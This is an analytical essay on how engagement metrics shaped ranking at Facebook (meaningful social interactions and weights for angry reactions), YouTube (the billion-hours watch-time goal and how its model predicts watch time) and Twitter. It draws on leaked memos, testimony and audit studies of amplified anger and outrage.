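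This term worried Facebook's integrity staff because, as researchers wrote in internal memos, misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". A post passed along through several reshares also reaches people who neither know nor follow its author, although the change was meant to bring friends and family closer.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

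Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. But posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the effects of giving weight to comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the feed was rewarding publishers' most divisive content. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, with many people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care struggled to reach readers. Peretti's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

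BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year, so he had a reason to complain regardless of what the feed rewarded. But in November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative. The researcher also checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. A publisher watching its own numbers would have learned that posts that upset people got more clicks, though the angry comments didn't necessarily cause the clicks, since a sensational headline could easily produce both. The researcher compared the feed to fast food and wrote that the financial incentives it created did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

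Political parties described doing what the researcher feared publishers would do. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Poland spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

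Parties that have turned nasty have an incentive to blame Facebook, and the 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own output. Still, the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and those in several countries gave the same explanation. An ordinary A/B test would also understate the harm they describe, because if a party writes nastier posts in response to the new ranking, users in both the test group and the control group see them.

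The politics of the change are less clear. Senior Republicans complained to Facebook in June 2018, and Brad Parscale, digital director of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, thought "healthy" was code for reducing the spread of conservative videos. But researchers who later compared local party pages found that shares of Republican posts had doubled relative to Democratic ones (Engadget, *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*). The rise in engagement with Republican pages did not happen on Twitter, which suggests a cause specific to Facebook. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not identify that cause without seeing the algorithm.

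### The weight of an angry face

According to the documents, Facebook gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like. Before the launch, an employee asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news (Nieman Lab, 2021, citing the Washington Post).

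Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's headline, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'". The objection is partly fair, because Facebook gave love, "haha", "wow" and "sad" the same weight as anger. The Cato Institute pointed out that angry was the least popular reaction and that people used love 25 to 30 times as often. Although angry reactions were rare overall, posts that attracted many of them still ranked above posts that earned only likes.

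Facebook reduced the angry reaction's weight in stages. In early 2020 it cut the weights of all reactions but kept them equal, and a researcher explained on an internal message board that colleagues were wary of passing judgement on different emotions. By July 2020 the angry reaction was down to 1.5 points, and staff proposed reducing it to zero. They had also considered 0.5 and asked the communications department which number would be "more externally defendable". Facebook set the weight to zero around October.

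The reported results are for that last cut. Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, but were just as active. Nieman Lab concluded that there had been no trade-off after all.

If so, concern for engagement can't have been a good reason for leaving the weight alone, and caution, slow research or a mistaken belief that the change would reduce engagement are better explanations for the delay. But the finding doesn't apply to the rest of the formula. Valuing angry reactions at zero would reduce the score of the school-closure post in the example from 516 to 471, still well above the wedding photograph. Removing the points for comments would reduce it to 156. Most of the points came from comments, and Facebook could not stop counting them without giving up much of what MSI was for.

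### Posts that scored too high to demote

Facebook could also demote posts that its software classified as probably harmful by cutting their scores, often by half. This works when the competing posts have similar scores. For example, a post with 600 points among others with 350 to 700 drops to 300 and ranks last.

A few posts, however, had scores as high as a billion. If a post had 800 million points and the next best had 900 points, halving the top score would still leave that post first in the feed with 400 million. Facebook would have to halve the score 20 times to move the post into second place. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

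The failure is easy to miss because the system did apply the penalty. An integrity team that counted demoted posts would have recorded this one as a success, and would have found the problem only by checking how many people still saw the post. Capping scores or moving demoted posts down a set number of places would have fixed the problem, but either would have meant changing the ranking rather than adding a penalty at the end.

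### The decision of April 2020

Integrity staff wanted to change the ranking itself. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. His colleagues later concentrated on a part of the ranking formula called downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

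Treating civic posts differently left a large gap because the software often failed to recognise them, especially outside English. Haugen later told the Senate that 80 to 90% of this sensitive content was still ranked in the old way. The solution was to remove the ranking term for every post, so that no software had to decide which posts were political. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal announcement, describes a one-month test of this idea and two other limits on resharing in countries at risk of violence. The team said its civic classifier had poor coverage in many of these countries. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, along with "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

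Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, took the proposal for a wider change to Zuckerberg. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she told colleagues in an April 2020 memo. He was open to testing the approach, she wrote, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Those words are Stepanov's account of a meeting, and they describe a condition, not a refusal. The memo is still the clearest evidence in this case of how Facebook weighed engagement against harm. In the terms used for A/B tests, Zuckerberg was treating MSI as a guardrail metric. But MSI includes the interactions that the change was supposed to prevent. If removing the downstream term stops 1,000 strangers from writing significant comments in a hostile argument, MSI falls by 1,000 × 30 × 0.3, or 9,000 points, which counts as a loss of meaningful interaction. Preventing more arguments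 therefore made the change more likely to fail the test.

Caution was reasonable, because removing the term from everything would also make it harder for a charity appeal or a good joke to spread, and under Facebook's theory of wellbeing, less interaction was bad for users. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much the wider change would have reduced MSI, or how large a reduction Zuckerberg would have considered material. The decision is hard to judge without knowing whether the loss would have been closer to 0.1% or 10%.

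Growth alone doesn't fully explain why MSI stayed important, because the ranking team had decided more than a year earlier that it was no longer a good way to increase visits. It seems to have stayed important because it was still the feed's official goal, and giving up some of it meant failing at what many people at Facebook had been told to do.

### What Haugen said about bonuses

Haugen offered a theory of this kind to a Senate committee on 5 October 2021. According to Rev's transcript, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*, Senator Maria Cantwell asked her whether there was any reason for the decision other than its effect on Facebook's numbers. "I don't know for certain," Haugen replied. She said that she and Jeff Horwitz, the Journal reporter, had read the record of the meeting and could not understand it. Their best theory was that "people's bonuses are tied to MSI", so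 a fall in MSI would have cost many people their bonuses and might have led some to leave. She stressed that this was "just our interpretation".

The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary* (2021) reported that, according to Haugen, the company tied the metric to employees' bonuses, but omitted her caveat that she was guessing. Haugen herself went slightly beyond the memo when she told the senators that Zuckerberg would not remove the term if it had "any impact" on MSI. Stepanov had written "material".

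Several parts of her theory have support. According to an internal note from December 2017, the News Feed organisation had decided to "goal on meaningful interactions". Because Facebook tied ratings and bonuses to team metrics, an engineer on a feed team whose goal was meaningful social interactions (MSI) probably stood to earn less if MSI fell. That would not apply to everyone at Facebook, because the company-wide part of the bonus depended on four other goals.

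Haugen cited no document showing that bonuses influenced Zuckerberg's decision, and there is reason to doubt that they were decisive, because the company could adjust teams' goals to account for safety changes. If a team aims to raise MSI by 3% and a safety change lowers it by 1%, the company can reduce the team's goal to 2% so that nobody's bonus suffers. Facebook's managers knew about this option. When they revised the MSI weights in September 2020, they told staff that they didn't expect to restate their goals but could discuss it if the metric jumped a lot.

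The day before the hearing, Facebook's representatives declined to say whether the company tied employees' rewards to the performance of the algorithm. Zuckerberg had often insisted that it did not reward them for the time people spent on the platform, but MSI is a different metric, so his statement could be true even if Facebook rewarded staff for MSI.

Zuckerberg, who set the condition, had less to fear from a performance review than any other employee. The April 2020 decision is therefore better evidence that Facebook's leadership put engagement first than that engineers did so for the sake of their ratings. Haugen's broader testimony partly supports this reading. She described a company so reliant on measurement that "The metrics make the decision", and added that relying on them was itself a decision, for which Zuckerberg was responsible. She also said that growth projects regularly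 undid the work of integrity teams because the two groups sat in separate parts of the organisation, which would be a problem even if pay did not depend on performance.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook maintained that it had changed the feed for the reason it gave in 2018. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from October 2021, attributes the change to internal and external research showing that engagement with friends and family was better for people's wellbeing. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of assigning false motives to Facebook's leaders and employees. Facebook also complained that the leaks were selective. The complaint has some merit, since Haugen chose what to copy and research that found no problem may be missing, but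 the company could have addressed this by publishing the rest.

The best evidence of Facebook's good intentions is that it made the change even though it expected users to spend less time on the platform. Hagey and Horwitz confirm that time on the platform fell, but the November 2019 research note lists time spent looking at the feed among the things that rose during 2018. Both could be true if people watched fewer videos elsewhere on Facebook, or if the fall was temporary. In either case, Facebook had replaced one form of engagement with another that it expected to be better for business in the long run, as Zuckerberg had told users when he announced the change.

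The staff memo also argues that a change to one platform's ranking cannot explain political polarisation, which began rising in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. This is a good reply to anyone who blames Facebook for the divisions in American society, but it does not address the narrower claim by Facebook's researchers that the new ranking rewarded angry posts and that publishers and political parties were responding by making more of them.

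Facebook said it continually updated the weights in its formula in response to research and feedback. It revised them several times, and in 2020 it planned to stop counting some worthless interactions, such as deleted comments and single-character comments. In August 2021, sixteen months after Stepanov's memo, it announced wider tests of a feed that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. Meta extended its reduction of political content worldwide by July 2022, then reversed the policy in January 2025.

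## YouTube's goal of a billion hours a day

Facebook made MSI the main target for its feed. YouTube, which Google owns, went further and organised the whole company around a single target from late 2012 until the autumn of 2016, which was to get people to watch a billion hours of video a day.

The fullest account comes from two of the managers responsible, Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, and Cristos Goodrow, who ran the engineering of search and recommendations. *Stretch*, their chapter in John Doerr's 2018 book *Measure What Matters*, describes the goal as a triumph. Doerr wrote the book to promote OKRs, so a success story is expected, but Wojcicki and Goodrow are frank about how much the number dominated their work.

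### From views to watch time

When Goodrow took over recommendations in 2011, the software favoured videos that people were likely to click. This rewarded uploaders for enticing titles and thumbnails (the small preview images), whatever the video contained. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Goodrow gives the example of someone looking for footage of a recent fight. The thumbnail shows a punch landing, but the video shows a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer keeps trying other videos, and the system counts a view for each one, even when it disappoints.

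In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He wanted the company to judge itself by how long people watched. Many colleagues objected. Creators cared about views, and YouTube showed ads only before videos, so fewer video starts meant less revenue, at least at first. Google's search engineers took pride in sending people away quickly to the page they needed.

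Goodrow illustrated the disagreement with a hypothetical user who searches for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, but the viewer may or may not learn to tie a bow tie. The search engineers would have put the short video first, but Goodrow wanted the long one first. He argued that "By definition, viewers are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video" than all of a one-minute video.

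Goodrow won the argument for watch time after six months, and YouTube switched its recommendations to that metric on 15 March 2012. Daily views fell by about 20%, but as many people visited as before, and they watched for longer. One uploader, who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, phoned to complain that he would have to go back to work.

The switch helped people who had been clicking on misleading thumbnails, and YouTube made it despite the immediate loss of advertising revenue. But watch time is still a measure of engagement, and in saying "by definition", Goodrow assumed that people who watch longer are happier, which is the point in dispute. Someone who is late for a wedding and sits through seven minutes of jokes is not obviously happier than someone who has already tied their tie and left. YouTube made the same assumption in 2012, when it told creators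 that more watching was a signal that viewers were happier. It added that longer viewing also created more opportunities for revenue.

### Setting the goal and dividing it up

Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, announced the billion-hour goal at a leadership meeting in November 2012. Beforehand, he asked a few colleagues when the company could reach it. They thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 "sounded weird", and they settled on the end of 2016 just before he went on stage. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* also dates the goal to that autumn, and attributes it to the then chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his lieutenants.

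Wojcicki and Goodrow call this a tenfold increase, which seems generously rounded up. YouTube told creators in 2012 that people watched more than 4 billion hours a month, or about 133 million a day, so a billion would be 7.5 times as much. Lanier (2026), in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, gave the US Senate internal slides from March 2013 showing 175 million hours a day. Reaching a billion from there required less than a sixfold increase, or about 55% a year for four years. Lanier represented a woman who sued YouTube, and her commentary is partisan, but the slides came from the company itself.

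Managers split the goal into yearly objectives and quarterly key results. The example in Doerr's book, with the figures blanked out, sets percentage increases for the search and main app teams and for viewing on televisions. It also sets targets for children's engagement and gaming, in hours watched per day, and for virtual reality. A team working on children's videos therefore had to deliver its own share of the billion hours.

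Daily watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the average time each one watches. Wojcicki worried that YouTube was relying too much on the average. She saw more room for growth in attracting new people than in "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube". But ten million new viewers who watch for an hour each add as much toward the goal as ten million existing viewers who go from one hour to two, even though the second group is much more likely to contain people who regret it.

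Goodrow's name appeared beside the goal at every weekly staff meeting, with a coloured bar showing whether he was on track. He told Mehrotra he would resign if YouTube missed the deadline. Yet Google was unusually tolerant of failure on deliberately ambitious "stretch" goals and expected teams to achieve about 70% of them on average. Neither manager mentions a bonus or a performance rating in connection with the goal. If their account is complete, a public number and a manager's pride were enough to keep engineers working toward the goal for years, which suggests that changing the bonus formula alone would not remove the pressure.

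By July 2016 growth had slipped, and Goodrow asked his team to consider reordering its projects. Engineers were looking for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and they found around 150 that year. Even at 0.2% each, those changes would together have raised watch time by about 35%. YouTube passed a billion hours a day one weekend that autumn, ahead of schedule, and announced it the following February (YouTube, 2017).

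### Teaching the model to predict watch time

A goal like this affects viewers only once engineers build it into the software. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system that, like LinkedIn's, gathers candidates and then ranks them. Its ranking model was trained to predict how long a viewer would watch each video if shown it.

The method is a small change to logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting whether something will happen. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) sets out the algebra. The training data consist of occasions on which YouTube showed someone a video, and each occasion ended in a click or no click. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which are the clicks divided by the non-clicks. YouTube instead gave each click a weight equal to the time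 the person then spent watching, and left every non-click with a weight of 1. If the system shows a video *N* times, *k* people click and *T* is the total time they watch, the model learns:

weighted odds = *T* ÷ (*N* − *k*)

YouTube wants to estimate *T* ÷ *N*, the average watch time per showing. People click on only about 1% of the videos they see, so *N* − *k* is almost the same as *N*, and the weighted odds are close to *T* ÷ *N*.

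The figures below apply this to Goodrow's fight example and are invented. YouTube shows each video 1,000 times.

| | Man talking about the fight | Footage of the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 10 |
| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 6 |
| Odds of a click | 20 ÷ 980 = 0.020 | 10 ÷ 990 = 0.010 |
| Weighted odds | 10 ÷ 980 = 0.0102 | 60 ÷ 990 = 0.0606 |
| True minutes per showing | 0.010 | 0.060 |

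A model that predicts clicks scores the video of the man in his living room twice as high as the footage. With the weights, it scores the footage about six times as high as the video of the man. Goodrow wanted that result, and most viewers would too.

The same arithmetic favours the ten-minute bow tie video with jokes over the one-minute lesson. If 1% of people click on the lesson and watch it all, it averages 0.01 minutes of watch time per showing. If the longer video holds people for seven minutes, it matches that with a click rate of 0.14%. It can therefore rank first even if six out of seven interested people would have preferred the lesson.

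The formula does not account for why someone kept watching, so a lecture and a conspiracy theory video get the same score if people watch them for the same number of minutes.

At a conference in March 2017, someone asked Paul Covington, the paper's lead author, how engineers decide what their algorithms should aim for. He replied that "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric" and that the engineers then increase it. By his account, the people who wrote the model had little say over its target.

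### Warnings and refusals

In April 2019 Bloomberg published an investigation based on interviews with more than twenty current and recent employees, most of them unnamed. The investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, reported that YouTube's leaders ignored warnings about false and extreme videos because they feared losing engagement. "We were so in the weeds trying to hit our goals", one former senior manager said.

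During the years of the billion-hour goal, Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, suggested that YouTube keep hosting videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The idea reached the head of YouTube policy and went no further. YouTube adopted a very similar policy in January 2019. It must have had the means earlier, because Goodrow has since written that its software was already keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations in 2011.

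The investigation doesn't establish why YouTube rejected Zunger's idea, and some of its other examples date from after the company met its goal in October 2016. In February 2018, after a video calling survivors of a school shooting "crisis actors" had spread on the site's trending page, policy staff proposed limiting the page to vetted news sources, but management refused. The person who described this didn't know the reason, but noted that YouTube was then trying to increase the time people spent on news videos. If that was the reason, YouTube was still prioritizing watch time more than a year after meeting its goal.

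Motives other than engagement also shaped the company's decisions. A former executive said that lawyers had discouraged staff from searching for troubling videos, because knowing about them could weaken the company's legal position. Senior managers also sometimes rejected plans to reward engagement. In October 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, turned down a scheme to pay creators according to how many people watched and for how long. Two people familiar with the discussion said he feared it would show viewers more of what they already believed, while another said he rejected it because of its complexity.

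YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else. Wojcicki and Goodrow's best evidence is a decision to stop recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, the change had reduced watch time by half a percent, as much as two or three of the gains Goodrow's engineers were seeking, but YouTube kept the change. After three months, watch time had recovered and then risen.

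This shows that managers would accept a loss of watch time. It also shows that a short A/B test can mislead, since a company that decided after three weeks on watch time alone would have undone the change. But it is one example, chosen by the managers, and the loss was small and brief. They also write that once the goal existed they "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time", and that they built internal consensus before accepting a loss. A proposal that protected viewers but reduced watch time therefore faced an extra hurdle.

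The argument reached a jury in 2026, in a case brought by a young woman who had used YouTube since the age of six. Goodrow testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer, Lanier, pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. Lanier's exhibits include a slide from February 2016 in which the main app team aspired to make the app "Addictive". Product teams sometimes use the word loosely to mean enjoyable, but the same slide said that the app should compel people to come back more often. Goodrow's statement may be accurate about YouTube in 2026, but it is hard to reconcile with the period from 2013 to 2016, when the billion hours was, in Wojcicki's words, "a religion at YouTube". The jury found against Meta and YouTube in March, and YouTube has appealed (Huamani,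 *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*, 2026).

### Surveys and the 2019 demotions

YouTube began moving away from pure watch time before it reached a billion hours a day. Wojcicki says recommendations first used satisfaction in 2015, while a spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) said the change came in 2016. By 2019 the company also had an internal metric called "quality watch time".

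Goodrow explained the surveys on YouTube's blog in 2021. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so the company trains a model on the responses it gets to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube checks the predictions against real responses kept out of the training data.

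In a simplified version, a twelve-minute video that half its viewers would rate highly counts as six valued minutes. An eight-minute video that 90% would rate highly counts as 7.2, so it ranks first even though people watch it for less time. Goodrow explained the change by saying that people regret some of what they watch, as he did after staying up late watching random videos. Ten years earlier, he had argued that longer viewing meant happier viewers by definition.

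Surveys can't solve every problem, because a viewer may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube uses a separate process for "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators judge whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and software trained to imitate their judgements finds such videos across the site and demotes them. When YouTube announced this in January 2019, it expected the change to affect less than 1% of videos. Those videos would remain available in search and could still be recommended to a channel's subscribers.

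YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (December 2019) reported that, after more than 30 changes, Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos that the system recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with the start of the year.

That 70% drop is large, but it covers only viewing that came through such recommendations. Suppose Americans had been watching 100 hours of borderline video, 40 of them through such recommendations. A 70% cut would reduce the 40 hours to 12 and the total to 72, a fall of 28%, provided nobody found the same videos some other way. YouTube also used its own definition of borderline, and any video its software failed to recognise would be neither demoted nor counted.

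By 2021, YouTube aimed to keep views of borderline videos that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. If watch time were proportional to views, 0.5% of a billion hours a day would still be 5 million hours.

YouTube now describes its targets in terms of satisfaction. In early 2026, its help page listed two goals for the algorithm, to help people find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". In 2025, Search Engine Journal quoted Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, saying that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. In a September 2026 interview on YouTube's channel for creators, which PPC Land summarised, he said that no single metric was a good indicator of value, that a viewer may keep watching for a payoff that never comes, and that the weight of each signal varies with the person and the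 device.

Beaupré gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much weight YouTube gives a survey answer relative to another ten minutes of viewing. He did say that YouTube would not have launched its redesigned desktop homepage if it had reduced viewership, so a fall in viewing can evidently still stop a launch, even if time spent is no longer the official goal.

### Recommendations or viewers' own preferences?

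Whether YouTube's pursuit of this goal led people to extreme videos is a separate question from whether managers ignored warnings. Recommendations could have a large influence, since they accounted for 700 million of the billion hours watched each day, according to WBUR (2019).

YouTube's own 70% figure is evidence that its system had been recommending borderline videos to people who did not subscribe to the channels, since it could not otherwise have cut those recommendations so sharply. The figure doesn't show whether those people had been looking for such videos. Goodrow said in 2021 that recent published papers, which he did not name, had found that recommendations don't steer viewers toward extreme content, and that what people watch on YouTube reflects preferences visible in their other online habits.

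Goodrow also argued that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying the Earth is round. But an average across all viewers is the wrong test of a system that ranks videos separately for each person. A video that nearly everyone avoids can still have the highest predicted watch time for the few who like it. A group of videos can also have high total engagement without a high average. Around early 2018, according to the Daily Herald, a YouTube employee treated "alt-right" videos as a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming.

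A fair test would separate the effect of the software's recommendations from the viewer's own choices. Researchers could copy a real person's viewing history into an automated account, let that account follow only the recommendations, and compare the result with what the person went on to watch. If the person's viewing became more extreme than the automated account's, preference would be the better explanation, though earlier recommendations might have helped to form that preference. A study of YouTube after January 2019 would test a system that already demoted borderline videos. If it found that this system did not push viewers toward extreme videos, the finding might not apply to the earlier system that engineers tuned to reach a billion hours a day.

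Viewers can tell YouTube they dislike a recommendation, but many don't know how. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) includes a survey of 300 American adults who use the site, 44% of whom didn't know about the "Not interested" button. Most of those who did know about it had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. Mozilla, which campaigns for more control over such systems, collected stories from people who kept seeing unwanted videos after following YouTube's instructions, but stories gathered by a campaign can't show how common the problem is.

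## The Twitter audit: does engagement ranking amplify anger?

A feed may be full of angry posts because the software favours them or because the user chose to follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tried to separate these causes on Twitter. They compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for people in February 2023 with the tweets the same people would have seen at the same moment in a feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The ranked tweets were angrier and more hostile to political opponents. The researchers did not look at how Twitter judged or paid its engineers.

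### Two feeds for the same person

The participants were 806 American adults from a crowd-work site who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that hid the Twitter page from the participant and copied the first ten tweets the ranking software had chosen. Meanwhile, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They left out advertisements. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

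Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two feeds shuffled together. For each tweet, they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

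Both feeds came from the same person at the same moment, so differences between them can't be due to the day's news or the person's choice of accounts. The researchers also published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

### Angrier tweets, in numbers

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the averages behind the headline results in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. The scales run from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely") for emotions, from −2 ("much worse") to 2 ("much better") for feelings about political opponents, and from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes") for the wish to see similar tweets.

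| Measure | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's sadness | 0.29 | 0.38 | +0.22 |
| Author's anxiety | 0.39 | 0.49 | +0.23 |
| Reader's own anger | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Feelings about political opponents | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wants similar tweets, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
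| Wants similar tweets, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The standard deviation (SD) here is the typical spread between participants' averages. If those averages followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD would make a feed from the middle of the range angrier than 68% of chronological feeds. On the rating scale, the same rise is about two points in total across ten tweets, as if one tweet went from "not at all" angry to "somewhat" angry and the other nine stayed the same. The rise looks larger in SDs because averages over ten tweets vary much less than single tweets do.

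Sadness and anxiety rose about half as much as anger, equivalent to roughly one step on the rating scale for one tweet in ten. Happiness expressed in tweets hardly changed, so the ranking did not amplify every emotion. Anger rose most among political tweets, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the share of all tweets that attacked the other political side rose from 8.5% to 11.6%.

The drop of 0.17 SD in feelings about opponents is equivalent to one answer changing from "the same as before" to "worse" for about every 27 tweets. Another team found that people view around 30 tweets in a sitting, so this is roughly one changed answer per visit. The study does not show whether these effects accumulate or fade.

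Participants liked the ranked feed slightly better than the chronological feed overall. The gain of 0.06 SD is equivalent to one tweet in 43 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". They liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, and this difference was larger, equivalent to one in 15 moving from "yes" to "indifferent". Even so, "yes" answers outnumbered "no" answers by about 46 percentage points for the political tweets in the ranked feed. The paper's summary, that users "do *not* prefer the political tweets selected by the algorithm", is accurate as a comparison with the chronological feed but is easily misread to mean that users didn't want these tweets.

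Readers felt more of all four emotions with the ranked feed, including anger. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their feeds bring people back, and contented people presumably return. Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so it was a success by the usual standard for a launch.

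### The feed people asked for

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the survey answers. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. Some of this difference was inevitable, because people rarely say they want more of what has just upset them.

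The drawback is that nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets that leaned toward the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat using this feed would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. Its tweets also did not significantly improve how readers felt about either party, compared with the tweets Twitter chose.

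Suppose a participant says "yes" to 13 of the 20 tweets. Only ten fit, so three must be dropped, and random tie-breaking could drop any of the 13. Dropping hostile tweets first still gives the participant ten tweets they asked for. Milli and colleagues found that this change greatly reduced hostility toward opponents without showing people more from their own side.

The study's pool had only twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform could search hundreds of posts for civil ones from the other side, which participants might have welcomed. Nobody used the third feed, so the study also can't show how much time or revenue a company would lose by switching to it. Northwestern University (2026) has reported a live test of a different remedy, a feed that shows less from people who post constantly and makes toxic posts less likely to appear. In a two-month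 trial covering about 20 million posts, it cut exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment.

### What authors learn from likes

Comparing two feeds at one moment also doesn't show how ranking may affect the people who write the posts. If angry tweets reach more readers, they can collect more likes and shares, and the people who wrote them may conclude that anger gets a better response. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested this last step in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*.

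Researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court in 2018. The others, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from an overbooked plane. For each person, the researchers checked whether getting extra likes and shares for outrage one day predicted more outrage the next. They allowed for how much the person tweeted, how outraged they had been over the past week, and the likes their other tweets received.

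Feedback had a small effect on outrage. When the feedback on someone's outrage doubled, they expressed 2–3% more the next day they tweeted. A person who normally posts one outraged tweet a day would need about 40 days of doubled feedback to post one extra. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers reward. It was also weaker in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common and people could see what was normal without waiting for likes.

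These records can't prove that the likes caused the outrage, because someone growing angrier for other reasons may also move into a more extreme circle. So the researchers ran two experiments on an imitation of Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with a reward for collecting likes. They chose outrage increasingly often when it earned more likes. In one half of the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more, and people learned to post those at least as readily.

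People learned to post whatever brought them likes, so a feed teaches them to post outrage only if outrage gets more likes than other posts. The evidence that it does is less clear than popular accounts suggest. Milli and colleagues point out that attempts to replicate the link between emotional language and engagement have had mixed results, and that the early studies did not account for whom people follow.

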